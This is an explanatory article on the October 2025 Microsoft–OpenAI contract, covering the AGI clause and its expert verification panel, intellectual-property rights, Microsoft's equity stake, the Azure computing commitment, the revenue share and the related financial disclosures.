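# The October 2025 Agreement Between Microsoft and OpenAI

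## What did the two companies have before October 2025, and why did they renegotiate?

Microsoft and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced a new contract on 28 October 2025, as OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests). The contract replaced terms that went back to 2019. The companies amended it on 27 April 2026, when Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell access to OpenAI's models, as Axios reported in *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins* (2026).

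The companies have mostly published short summaries of their contracts. Much of what the public knows about the earlier terms comes from press reports with unnamed sources and from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and accused it of abandoning its nonprofit mission. A jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026 because Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), but the case had already made many internal documents public. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 of them, cautioned that the exhibits are a partial record that Musk's side selected to support its claims.

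### The 2019 bargain

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory funded by donations. In 2016 Sam Altman, now its chief executive, negotiated what he described to Musk as a $50 million donation of computing from Microsoft over three years. A year later OpenAI asked for far more, and Microsoft's cloud executives refused because of the cost. Donations would not cover the machines OpenAI wanted, and in March 2019 it announced a "capped-profit" company beneath the nonprofit. Outsiders could now invest, but their returns were capped, at 100 times their investment for the first group of backers according to Fortune (2019).

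Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, with an option to invest a second billion. Microsoft (2019) announced in a press release that OpenAI had agreed to move its services to Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, work with Microsoft to build new supercomputing technology there, and make Microsoft its preferred partner for commercializing new AI technologies. Microsoft also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider.

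In its own announcement the same day, OpenAI (2019) described the licensing more narrowly, writing that it intended to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the very capable kind of AI that OpenAI exists to build. The company explained that it needed a lot of capital for computing and that building a product to earn the money would have changed its focus, so it would license intermediate technology and keep working towards AGI. Greg Brockman, one of its founders, told Fortune that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology, and would refuse if a licence conflicted with its mission.

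The announcement gave no explicit reason for excluding AGI from the licence, but documents from those years make the reason fairly clear. OpenAI expected AGI to be worth an extraordinary amount, and it wanted the nonprofit, rather than an investor, to decide what happened to it. The term sheet that Altman sent to Musk in August 2018, which is among the exhibits in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit and stated that the nonprofit's directors owed their duties only to the nonprofit. It advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody could say what role money would play after AGI. In a text to Musk in October 2022, Altman defended the capped-profit structure as the only way he had seen to raise enough capital and still be able to "give the AGI to humanity". The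 cap limited how much money investors could take out, and the AGI exclusion prevented a commercial partner from taking the technology.

Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the provision in 2019, The Information reported, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. They had more immediate reasons for investing. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, had written that June that he was "very, very worried" about how far Google was ahead in training models. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, thought the profit cap was so high that it hardly constrained anyone, and expected most of the money to come from OpenAI's spending on Azure.

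Microsoft also obtained the power to block a reorganization of OpenAI on its own, although it had no seat on the board. This power drew little notice at the time. According to an internal OpenAI memo of June 2019 that GeekWire found among the exhibits, "Major Decisions", including any change to the company's structure, needed the approval of a majority of the outside investors, weighted by how much each had contributed. Microsoft had contributed 85% of the total.

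### What would count as AGI

OpenAI's Charter, the statement of principles it published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The 2019 contract, a 36-page document that became public in 2026 as a trial exhibit, used nearly the same words. TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes the contract's definition as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work."

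The Charter's definition works well enough as a mission statement but leaves a lot open as a contract term, including which humans the system has to outperform, how to count "most" work, and whether it must do the work in practice or only on a test. OpenAI's board had the power to decide whether a system qualified. The software developer Simon Willison, who traced the clause through successive announcements in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), observed that an agreement that depends on knowing when AGI has arrived needs something more concrete than the Charter's sentence.

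When Microsoft made its $10 billion investment in 2023, the companies added a test called "Sufficient AGI", which The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030* describes from later press reports. Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that the company's AI could generate the maximum profits investors were entitled to. This was a definite sum because returns were capped. Microsoft's cap alone was $92 billion at the time and has risen since. Microsoft also had to approve how the board made this determination.

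The public first heard of this in December 2024, when The Information reported, from documents OpenAI had distributed to investors, that the profits totaled about $100 billion for the earliest investors, including Microsoft. The profit test was an addition to the Charter-style definition, although many readers took the report to mean that the two companies had defined AGI as $100 billion in profit. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI had to earn the money. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* described systems that "need to generate" the returns, but the wording Willison quotes refers to systems with "the ability to generate" them, and the fuller account from 2025 agrees that the profits did not have to materialize.

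OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so it could not have invoked the clause for years if the test required profits actually earned. A test of its ability to earn those profits rested on a forecast, which the board could have made at any time, though Microsoft could then have disputed the method.

It is also unclear what Microsoft stood to lose. Willison writes that its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have become void once AGI arrived. GeekWire and *Leaked Documents Show OpenAI Has a Very Clear Definition of ‘AGI’* report that Microsoft would have lost access only to new technology and kept the models it already had. Even losing only new technology would have hurt Microsoft, because it had built Copilot, its AI assistant, on OpenAI's models and needed the next ones to keep it competitive. Microsoft could not easily have made its own replacement,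 either. The Wall Street Journal reported, again citing unnamed sources, that the contract barred Microsoft from developing AGI itself until 2030.

### The January 2025 terms

By the start of 2025, the computing arrangement was also under strain because OpenAI wanted more capacity than one supplier was providing. In January, when the Stargate data-center project was announced, Microsoft gave up its exclusivity on new capacity in exchange for a right of first refusal. OpenAI could now get new capacity from another provider, but only if Microsoft declined to supply it. Microsoft also agreed to let OpenAI build additional capacity, mainly for research and training models, and OpenAI committed to a large new purchase from Azure.

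The rest of the contract stayed in place through 2030. Microsoft kept its rights to use OpenAI's models and infrastructure technology in its own products. OpenAI's API, which outside developers use to build on its models, remained exclusive to Azure. Each company continued to pay the other a share of revenue. Microsoft's announcement did not mention AGI.

### Who needed whom in 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would dismantle its capped-profit structure. It was asking investors for tens of billions of dollars, and the cap on returns made them harder to persuade. OpenAI's first plan would have removed the nonprofit from control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, objected, and OpenAI settled on a compromise.

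Under the compromise, investors' capped claims became ordinary shares with no limit on returns in OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, holds a minority of the shares but remains in control because it appoints and removes the corporation's directors. The Foundation's safety and security committee can also halt the release of a new model, as *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit* explains.

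OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to convert. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who works on corporate deals, testified that the approval rights from 2019 covered the conversion. The Japanese investor SoftBank had agreed to lead a $40 billion financing of OpenAI. *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit* reports that half of the financing depended on the restructuring. GeekWire found in the court filings that the deadline was the end of the year, so OpenAI stood to lose about $20 billion if Microsoft did not act by then.

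OpenAI had the AGI clause in its contract with Microsoft. Altman and other executives believed they were close to being able to declare AGI, according to people cited in OODA Loop's *OpenAI Microsoft rift hinges on how smart AI can get*. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark. On a podcast in February 2025, he dismissed the idea of a company awarding itself an AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking", The Decoder reported. He preferred a test of 10% annual economic growth worldwide, which would put AGI far beyond anything an OpenAI board was likely to declare. A month later, OpenAI wrote that it no longer expected AGI to come as a sudden break, and now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of ever more useful systems. The contract treated AGI as a single event with a date, but neither company was publicly describing it that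 way.

By June the two disputes were linked. The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that Microsoft was withholding approval of the restructuring because it wanted the AGI clause removed. It also reported a rumor that OpenAI was considering legal action over anti-competitive behavior. In public, the companies said only that talks were continuing and that they were optimistic.

Microsoft's position looks stronger. It could use its veto at once and lose little by doing so, while OpenAI had a deadline. Declaring AGI would have been risky for OpenAI, because the declaration could be challenged over the definition and, under the 2023 test, over the method. But Microsoft also had reasons to settle. Its rights ran out in 2030 whatever happened, and its investment would be worth less if OpenAI could not raise money. Fortune (2025) called the Microsoft talks, which lasted nearly a year, the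 main obstacle to the restructuring.

The two companies also had to agree on how many shares Microsoft's claim to capped profits was worth. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, valued OpenAI at between $122 billion and $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, advising OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. Microsoft's bank probably produced the lower figure because a claim capped in dollars makes up a larger part of a smaller company.

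### From memorandum to contract

On 11 September 2025 the companies announced that they had signed a memorandum of understanding. In a three-sentence joint statement (OpenAI, 2025), they described the memorandum as non-binding, said they were working on a definitive agreement, and affirmed their shared commitment to safety. The statement did not mention Microsoft's stake, the AGI clause, rights to the technology or computing. According to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s deal with Microsoft could pave the way for a potential IPO*, both companies referred Fortune back to the statement when it asked for more. On the day of the announcement, Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, added that the nonprofit would stay in control and receive a stake worth more than $100 billion.

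Court filings later showed that the memorandum gave the companies 45 days to finish and set Microsoft's stake at 32.5%, which a SoftBank-led funding round then diluted to roughly 27%. It is less clear what terms on AGI, if any, the memorandum included. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Microsoft reach an understanding over ongoing contract negotiations* treated the AGI clause as still unsettled in September and took the memorandum's non-binding form as a sign that the difficult points remained open.

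In October, Delaware's attorney general issued a statement of no objection, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune that his office would not oppose the plan in court. His office had secured concessions on charitable assets and safety, and a promise that OpenAI would stay in the state. The restructuring closed on 28 October, two days after the 45 days ran out, and the companies announced the definitive agreement the same day. The agreement kept the AGI clause, but OpenAI's board could no longer trigger it alone, because an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025).

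## Who would decide that AGI had arrived, and what would change for Microsoft?

Under the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI would declare that it had reached AGI, and an independent expert panel would then verify the declaration. Judging from the announcement, only OpenAI could start the process. The companies mentioned no way for Microsoft to call the panel or for the panel to examine a system on its own initiative. The procedure also applied only to OpenAI's own claims, so an AGI built by Google or Microsoft would apparently not have triggered it.

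The panel must have been able to reject a declaration of AGI, because several other terms depended on whether it verified AGI. The announcement is less clear on this point, since OpenAI wrote that the panel "will" verify a declaration, which makes approval sound like a formality.

### What the companies kept private

The companies described the panel in a single sentence in their list of changes and referred to its verdict a few other times. They did not disclose who would sit on it, who would appoint them, what criteria they would apply, how certain they would have to be, or whether the losing side could appeal. It is also unclear whether OpenAI could have declared AGI again a month after a rejection, with a better model, or would have had to wait longer.

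The best clue to how the panel would work comes from BG2's *All things AI w @altcap @sama & @satyanadella*, a joint podcast interview with the two chief executives released on 31 October 2025. The host, Brad Gerstner, who owns OpenAI shares, said he understood that the two companies would "basically select a jury" and that it would have to decide fairly quickly. Neither chief executive confirmed or disputed this, though Altman had corrected Gerstner on a different term a few minutes earlier. If Gerstner was right, Microsoft would have a say in who judged OpenAI's claim. He did not explain what would happen if the companies could not agree on the jury's members.

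The contract did define AGI. In a joint statement of 27 February 2026, which Willison quotes, the companies wrote that the "contractual definition of AGI" and the process for applying it had not changed. They did not publish the definition. The contract probably did not keep the 2023 profit test in its old form, because the recapitalization had just abolished the caps the test depended on. The 2019 wording is therefore the most likely candidate, but this is a guess.

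A public share offering could settle the matter, since companies listed in the United States generally have to file their most important contracts. OpenAI submitted its preliminary paperwork to the Securities and Exchange Commission in June 2026, but did so confidentially (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). In September Altman ruled out going public that year (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). By 1 December the expected date had moved to the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*).

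There is no public evidence that the companies ever named a panelist, or that OpenAI asked for a verdict before the April 2026 amendment removed most of the reasons to seek one.

### What Microsoft could keep, and until when

The October agreement set different end dates for Microsoft's rights to two classes of OpenAI's intellectual property (IP). Its rights to research IP, the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models and systems, would last through 2030 or until the panel verified AGI, whichever came first.

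The companies' definition of research IP excluded a model's architecture (its basic design) and its weights (the numbers it acquires in training, which hold its abilities). It also excluded the code for running a finished model, the code for fine-tuning it (adapting it to a particular use), and the hardware and software of data centers. Microsoft kept its rights to all of these, so verification of AGI would not have taken away the weights of the models behind Copilot or those that Microsoft sold through Azure.

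The rest was presumably the knowledge needed to make the next model, such as how OpenAI prepares its data and which training methods had worked. Microsoft could use the weights and the code to run an OpenAI model and adapt it to its own products, while the research methods would have helped it build a competing model.

The companies said that research IP included, for example, models intended only for internal deployment or research, but they also said that it excluded model weights. They did not explain which rule would govern the weights of a model that OpenAI never released. This could have mattered a great deal after AGI, because OpenAI might have kept its strongest system in-house to speed up its own research. If that system counted as research IP, verification of AGI would have ended Microsoft's access to it, and Microsoft's rights to later models would have been worth less than they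 appeared.

Microsoft's largest gain on technology was still its rights to models developed after AGI. Its rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and included those later models, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Under the previous contract, Microsoft would have lost at least its access to new technology when AGI arrived. Fortune counted the change among the "significant concessions" that Microsoft appeared to have won.

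The companies did not define the guardrails or say who would set them. The guardrails could have been rules on how Microsoft's customers used a powerful model, or limits on which models Microsoft received. If OpenAI could set them alone, it would have kept some of the control that the AGI clause had given it.

The AGI clause was originally meant to keep AGI out of a commercial partner's hands, but the October terms largely abandoned that purpose. Microsoft would have received AGI along with everything else. The panel's verdict would have determined how exclusive Microsoft's rights were, how long OpenAI paid it, and whether it could still see the research methods.

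Microsoft did lose its rights to OpenAI's consumer hardware. Altman told BG2 that he expected consumer devices to become a significant business for OpenAI.

### Two cases compared

The end of exclusivity is harder to date because the companies named no year in the announcement. They wrote that Microsoft would keep its exclusive IP rights and API exclusivity on Azure "until Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)". Edwards (2025), in *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement*, wrote that the exclusive partnership extended through 2032, and Gerstner assumed the same date on the podcast.

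Altman gave Gerstner a different date, saying OpenAI would keep "stateless APIs", which remember nothing between requests, exclusively on Azure through 2030 and distribute everything else elsewhere. The January 2025 terms also ran through 2030, which makes his answer more credible. He did not say whether Microsoft's exclusive licence to the IP would also end in 2030.

The table shows what would have happened in two cases under the October terms. The April 2026 amendment has since made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and the revenue share independent of AGI.

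| | The panel verifies AGI in mid-2028 | The panel never verifies AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Research IP | Microsoft's rights end in mid-2028 | Microsoft's rights end after 2030 |
| Model and product IP | Rights continue through 2032 and include post-AGI models, with safety guardrails | Rights continue through 2032 |
| Exclusive IP rights | Exclusivity ends in mid-2028, but Microsoft can still use the models and products | No end date announced; exclusivity could not outlast the rights themselves, which end after 2032 |
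| API exclusivity on Azure | Ends in mid-2028 | Ends after 2030, according to Altman |
| Revenue share | The agreement ends in mid-2028, though OpenAI may still owe delayed payments | Continues to the end of the term, which Gerstner put at 2032 |

The mid-2028 dates for exclusivity depend on "until AGI" meaning until the panel had verified it. Gerstner read the terms this way and neither chief executive disagreed, but the announcement is not explicit. Nadella agreed with Gerstner that the revenue share would run until AGI or the end of the term, but he did not confirm the year.

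In the first case, Microsoft would have lost two and a half years of access to OpenAI's research methods and up to four and a half years of revenue share. Gerstner supposed on the podcast that OpenAI paid 15% of $20 billion in revenue, or $3 billion a year. At that rate, four and a half years would come to $13.5 billion, though OpenAI expected its revenue to grow steeply. Microsoft could still have used OpenAI's models in its products through 2032.

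### Microsoft's own attempt at AGI

The October agreement lifted the reported ban on Microsoft developing AGI. Microsoft could now do so alone or with other companies, which gave it some protection against the panel's verdict and the end of its rights in 2032.

In an interview on the day of the announcement, summarized in TBPN Digest's *Satya Nadella live on TBPN* (2025), Nadella said a Microsoft AI team under Mustafa Suleyman was already building its own speech, image and text models alongside the OpenAI partnership. He also said he would welcome models from Anthropic and Google on Azure.

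Under the agreement, if Microsoft used OpenAI's IP to develop AGI before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to compute thresholds. Compute here means the amount of calculation used to train a model, which is a rough guide to how capable the model will be. The companies did not explain how the thresholds would work, but they were probably limits on the size of the models Microsoft could train using what it had learned from OpenAI. Such limits would have prevented Microsoft from overtaking OpenAI with OpenAI's own methods.

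The companies published no figure. They described the thresholds as significantly larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time, so in October 2025 the limit would not have stopped Microsoft from matching those models. It could have become a constraint within a few years if training runs kept growing. Microsoft could avoid the limit by not using OpenAI's IP, but it might have had trouble proving that it hadn't used any. Its staff had had access to OpenAI's technology for years, and there is no public account of how the companies would have distinguished between what Microsoft learned from that technology and what it worked out independently.

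As the announcement words it, the thresholds applied until someone *declared* AGI, whereas research rights and the revenue share depended on the panel *verifying* it. If the companies chose those words deliberately, a declaration by OpenAI would have released Microsoft from the thresholds even if the panel later rejected it. That would have given OpenAI a reason not to declare too early. But the announcement is a summary, and the contract may be more precise.

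### How good an arrangement was the panel?

The Verge's *OpenAI has an AGI problem* notes that OpenAI had an incentive to announce AGI as soon as it could and regain control of its IP, while Microsoft had an incentive to slow this down. Windows Central's *OpenAI won't sever its ties with Microsoft, even after declaring AGI* cites earlier claims that OpenAI planned to leave the partnership by declaring AGI prematurely, based on a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Whether or not those claims were true, Microsoft could not comfortably rely on what TechRadar's *Microsoft says ‘once AGI is declared by OpenAI’ it will be verified* calls a "rather vague trigger pullable by OpenAI alone".

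Giving the question to outsiders was sensible. Companies often let a neutral expert settle technical disputes that affect how much one owes the other, as when an accountant sets the final price of a business being sold. Without a panel, a contested declaration would probably have gone to court, where a judge or jury would have had to apply a one-sentence definition to a complicated AI system. Specialists could do this faster and with a better understanding of the evidence.

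Altman briefly defended the arrangement on BG2, saying that it was good to have a process and that he expected the technology to take "several surprising twists and turns". This is a reasonable argument for a panel over a fixed test, because any benchmark the companies wrote into a contract in 2025 might look irrelevant by 2028, while a group of people could take account of what had changed.

The other terms also limited the damage from a bad decision. Microsoft's research rights would have ended by 2030 even if the panel wrongly refused to verify AGI, and verifying it too early would not have cut Microsoft off from the models it needed.

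Critics focused on the secrecy. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* objected that there was no clear definition of AGI, no information about the criteria or the panel's members, and no independent oversight. It concluded that the companies with the most at stake were making the decision. The complaint about disclosure is fair, although private companies seldom publish their contracts, and the February statement later confirmed that the contract did define AGI. The conclusion does not account for how far the companies' interests diverged. Neither company was likely to accept a panel that favoured the other.

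That rivalry protected the companies from each other, but not anyone else. If the two agreed, they could change the procedure or drop it without asking the panel or the public. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* warned that AGI had become a label to apply or withdraw whenever convenient. The panel made this harder for OpenAI to do alone, but it didn't prevent the two companies from acting together, as the April amendment would show.

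A more serious difficulty is whether any panel could have answered the question. In August 2025 Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term", according to The Decoder, and on the day the deal was announced Nadella said that he and Altman agreed it had become "nonsensical" because people had redefined it so often. Nadella preferred to describe AI as "jagged", an idea he credited to the researcher Andrej Karpathy, because current models were exceptional at some tasks and unreliable at others. He thought the improvement from 99% reliability to 99.9% and beyond might come slowly. He wanted to judge progress one field at a time, asking for instance whether people could trust an AI agent's code as much as they trust the output of a compiler, the program that translates code for a machine.

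A system with uneven performance would have divided a panel. Suppose that a model wrote better software than most programmers and drafted better contracts than most lawyers, but made a serious mistake in one job out of a hundred. Whether it outperformed humans at "most economically valuable work" would depend on how the members weighed its average performance against its failures. The 2019 definition does not specify how to do this. If the October contract used the same sentence without further criteria, the members would have had to devise the test themselves.

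OpenAI's own plans could have produced such a case. In autumn 2025, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said they wanted to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder reported that they would leave the exact meaning of this goal until then, and would not look for a definition of AGI that everybody could accept. If OpenAI had built such a system and declared AGI on that basis, the panel would have had to decide, with billions of dollars at stake, whether ability in AI research was enough or whether the system also had to outperform people in other jobs, such as accountants and nurses.

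The panel's task was to settle a commercial question. A positive verdict would have ended Microsoft's exclusivity and left OpenAI freer to sell its technology through other clouds. The panel would have reviewed a system only after OpenAI declared AGI, so it would never have seen a dangerous model that fell short of the definition or that OpenAI preferred not to declare. The companies also announced no power for the panel to delay a release. TechRadar found it reassuring for the public that outsiders would check OpenAI's capabilities, and it wrote that AGI was now "a formal, technical milestone". This reads too much into the announcement, which contained no technical criteria.

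The Foundation's safety and security committee, led by Zico Kolter, remained responsible for safety. Kolter said the committee could ask OpenAI to delay a model's release until certain protections were in place, according to Fortune (2025). Under OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, he may also attend all board meetings of the for-profit company as an observer and see the information its board receives about AI safety. But he and the committee's three other members all sit on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, so the committee lacks the independence that the companies promised for the panel.

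## What did each side get in shares, money and computing?

Microsoft's claim to capped profits became shares in OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI valued them at about $135 billion, or roughly 27% of the company "on an as-converted diluted basis". This means the calculation treats convertible securities as if investors had already exchanged them for ordinary shares, and includes shares the company has promised but not yet issued, such as those covered by employees' stock options. The companies said the calculation included all owners, among them employees, investors and the OpenAI Foundation.

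If Microsoft's 27% stake was worth $135 billion, OpenAI as a whole was worth about $500 billion (135 / 0.27), well above the $353 billion that OpenAI's own bank had estimated during the negotiations. Microsoft had paid in $11.7 billion by the end of December 2025, according to its *Form 10-Q*, a quarterly report to the US securities regulator. On paper, its stake was therefore worth more than eleven times what it had paid.

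Microsoft's stake would have been 32.5% without OpenAI's recent funding rounds. OpenAI issued new shares to other investors in those rounds, which would reduce Microsoft's percentage even if Microsoft sold nothing. If the new shares explain the whole drop, those investors received about 17% of the enlarged company.

Dilution continued to reduce Microsoft's stake in 2026. It was still about 27% at the end of March, according to a summary of Microsoft's filing on bubbles.town, and about 25% at the end of June, according to Microsoft's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026). By the end of September it was about 24%, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026). A smaller stake can still be worth more if OpenAI's valuation rises. In early 2026 OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of $750 billion to $830 billion, according to a Bloomberg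 report carried by Ammon News. At the lower figure, a 25% stake would be worth about $188 billion.

### What the shares did not buy

Microsoft got much less control over OpenAI than its 27% stake might suggest. The OpenAI Foundation chooses the directors, so Microsoft cannot use its shares to elect them. The companies announced no board seat for Microsoft and did not say whether its 2019 power to block "Major Decisions" had survived. If that power lapsed, Microsoft gave up its strongest means of pressure on OpenAI when it approved the recapitalization.

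Microsoft accounts for its stake in OpenAI using the equity method, the usual treatment when an investor has significant influence over a business but cannot direct it. It does not combine OpenAI's finances with its own, as a parent company would. Microsoft also disclosed that its rights in a liquidation differ from its ownership percentage, so it would not simply receive 27% of whatever was left if OpenAI closed. It has not published those rights.

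After October 2025, most of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI probably came from its commercial contracts, and the largest of these was for computing.

### The $250 billion purchase

OpenAI contracted to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up the right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing capacity, which it had held since January 2025. Such a right can hurt a buyer even when nobody uses it, because a rival cloud company has less reason to make a good offer if it might spend months planning a data center for OpenAI and then lose the business to Microsoft. OpenAI could now negotiate with any supplier directly.

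Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's future computing purchases and got a very large order. The right had not obliged OpenAI to buy anything, and it was of little use when Microsoft's own data centers were full. Under the new agreement, OpenAI committed to spend a fixed amount with Microsoft, regardless of what it bought elsewhere. The commitment also meant Microsoft no longer had to choose between building everything OpenAI wanted and letting a competitor build it.

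The companies did not announce how many years OpenAI had to spend the money, how much it had to buy each year, or what it would owe if it bought less. These terms matter because, at the $20 billion a year that Gerstner supposed on BG2, the commitment equalled twelve and a half years of OpenAI's revenue, before it paid its staff or any other supplier. OpenAI could honour the contract only if it grew very quickly or kept raising money.

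Microsoft counts the purchase in its commercial backlog, the value of signed contracts for services it has yet to deliver. The backlog rose from $392 billion to $625 billion in the December 2025 quarter, and OpenAI accounted for 45% of the new total, according to TechCrunch's *Microsoft gained $7.6 billion from OpenAI last quarter*. OpenAI's share comes to about $281 billion.

### Where OpenAI could run its models and products

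In October 2025, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on the computing capacity OpenAI bought for its own use, including for training models. Azure remained the exclusive cloud for the API that outside developers used to reach those models.

| Activity | Where it could run under the October terms |
|---|---|
| Training and research | Any provider |
| API access to OpenAI's models | Azure only, until AGI |
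| API products developed with another company | Azure only |
| Products that are not APIs | Any cloud |
| API access for US national security customers | Any cloud |
| Open-weight models that meet the capability criteria | Anywhere, since users can download them |

API exclusivity brought Microsoft customers who might otherwise have had no reason to use Azure. If a bank built a customer-service assistant on an OpenAI model, for example, its software would send each question to the model through the API, and the model would run on Azure even if the bank kept all its other systems on Amazon's cloud. But OpenAI could run ChatGPT, its own product, wherever it liked.

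The October agreement also let OpenAI develop "some products" jointly with other companies, though Microsoft and OpenAI did not say which products. Any API built this way had to run on Azure, so a rival cloud company could help OpenAI build one but could not host it. Other joint products could run on any cloud. The announcement is slightly ambiguous about whether non-API products that OpenAI built alone could also do so, because the sentence allowing this directly follows the ones on joint development. Altman said on BG2 that OpenAI could distribute everything except stateless APIs elsewhere, which supports the broader reading.

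The harder problem was deciding what counted as an API. A company's programmers might, for example, use code to set up an AI agent that then works for days and remembers what it has done. Such an agent has features of both an API and a finished product. The announcement did not define the term, and OpenAI's later deal with Amazon tested the distinction between the two.

The national security exception let OpenAI provide API access to US government national security customers on any cloud. The companies gave no reason for it. Agencies that handle classified information can use only systems cleared for that purpose, and moving to another cloud is slow, so OpenAI would probably have lost some of this business if it had offered access only on Azure. As worded, the exception did not cover civilian agencies or allied governments.

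OpenAI also gained permission to release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Microsoft had a commercial reason to restrict such releases, because any cloud company can host a model with public weights and sell access to it, which makes exclusivity on Azure worthless for that model. The permission covered only models that "meet requisite capability criteria", and the companies did not publish those criteria. They most likely set an upper limit on capability, so that OpenAI could give away weaker models but not the ones Microsoft was paying to sell exclusively. The criteria may also have had a safety purpose, because a developer cannot recall weights after releasing them.

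### The revenue share

OpenAI also pays Microsoft a percentage of its revenue. The press usually reports 20%, but 24matins and Ammon News both note that neither company has publicly confirmed that figure. Gerstner used 15% on BG2. Microsoft confirmed in its annual report that it receives revenue-sharing payments, but gave no rate.

According to 24matins, TechCrunch reported in November 2025, from leaked documents, that Microsoft had received $865.8 million through the revenue share in the first nine months of that year. That amount cannot be used to check the 20% rate because it is net of the share of some of its own revenue that Microsoft was paying OpenAI. OpenAI's gross payments must have been higher, by an unknown amount.

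Under the October agreement, the revenue share would continue until the expert panel verified AGI. This term appears in the joint announcement, which OpenAI published and Microsoft supplied to the securities regulator as an exhibit to its *Form 8-K* (2025). The announcement gave end years for Microsoft's IP rights but not for the revenue share.

The reported end years for the payments have weaker support. Gerstner's date of 2032 remains unconfirmed. The 2030 date comes from the January 2025 terms and from the April 2026 amendment, which capped the payments and continued them until 2030. Neither source establishes what the companies agreed in October 2025. If the panel never verified AGI, the payments may have ended with some other part of the contract or continued indefinitely.

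The companies also agreed that OpenAI would make its payments "over a longer period of time". This helped OpenAI, which was losing money and needed cash for computing. For example, if it owed $3 billion for one year and paid in three equal yearly instalments, it would have an extra $2 billion to spend in the first year, in effect a loan from Microsoft. The companies did not disclose the schedule or say whether OpenAI would pay interest.

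### What Microsoft has reported

Microsoft owns so much of OpenAI that accounting rules treat OpenAI as a related party and require Microsoft to disclose dealings between the two. In the fiscal year ending 30 June 2026, Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI, including the revenue share. At that date, OpenAI still owed Microsoft $6.0 billion, and Microsoft had paid in $11.9 billion of its $13.0 billion investment commitment.

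Microsoft's own investment does not explain much of the $24.1 billion it earned from OpenAI in one year, although people often suspect AI suppliers of investing in customers and then counting the same money as sales when the customers spend it. The revenue was about twice what Microsoft had invested since 2019, and Microsoft paid in only about $0.2 billion between the end of December and the end of June. Most of the money must have come from OpenAI's customers and other investors. Those investors' money could still run out, so the revenue is not necessarily secure.

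Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI was $10 billion in the quarter that ended on 30 September 2026, according to the company's quarterly filing, as reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). That was up from an average of $6 billion a quarter in the previous fiscal year. Microsoft's total revenue for the quarter was $92.3 billion, according to its earnings release, *FY27 Q1*, so nearly 11% came from OpenAI. Bishop noted that this was more than Microsoft made from Xbox, search and advertising, or Windows licences for PCs and Surface devices. OpenAI's unpaid bills had grown to $7.2 billion, a little over two months of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI at the new rate.

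Microsoft has not disclosed how much of the total comes from Azure services and how much from the revenue share, 24matins reported. The split would show how profitable the relationship is, because Microsoft has to buy chips and electricity to earn Azure revenue but spends almost nothing to earn its revenue share.

Microsoft (2026) reported net income of $38.5 billion for the December 2025 quarter, or $30.9 billion without the effect of its investment in OpenAI. The $7.6 billion difference was an after-tax gain that came mainly from the recapitalization and brought Microsoft no cash. In a simplified example of how this can happen, an investor owns 30% of a company with net assets of $10 billion, which gives it a claim on $3 billion. If other investors put in $30 billion and the first investor's stake falls to 25%, its claim rises to $10 billion, a quarter of $40 billion. It records a gain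 of $7 billion without selling anything.

The gain was unusual. Microsoft had recorded a $3.1 billion loss on OpenAI in the previous quarter, and its gain in the September 2026 quarter was only $207 million. At the end of December 2025, Microsoft carried all its equity and other investments, including those in companies besides OpenAI, at $21.2 billion, so the value of its OpenAI stake in its accounts was well below $135 billion.

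Microsoft's adjusted profits exclude its share of OpenAI's losses but include revenue from OpenAI. When OpenAI loses money by spending heavily on Azure, the spending therefore raises Microsoft's adjusted results, but the loss does not lower them.

### Dependence on a customer it part-owns

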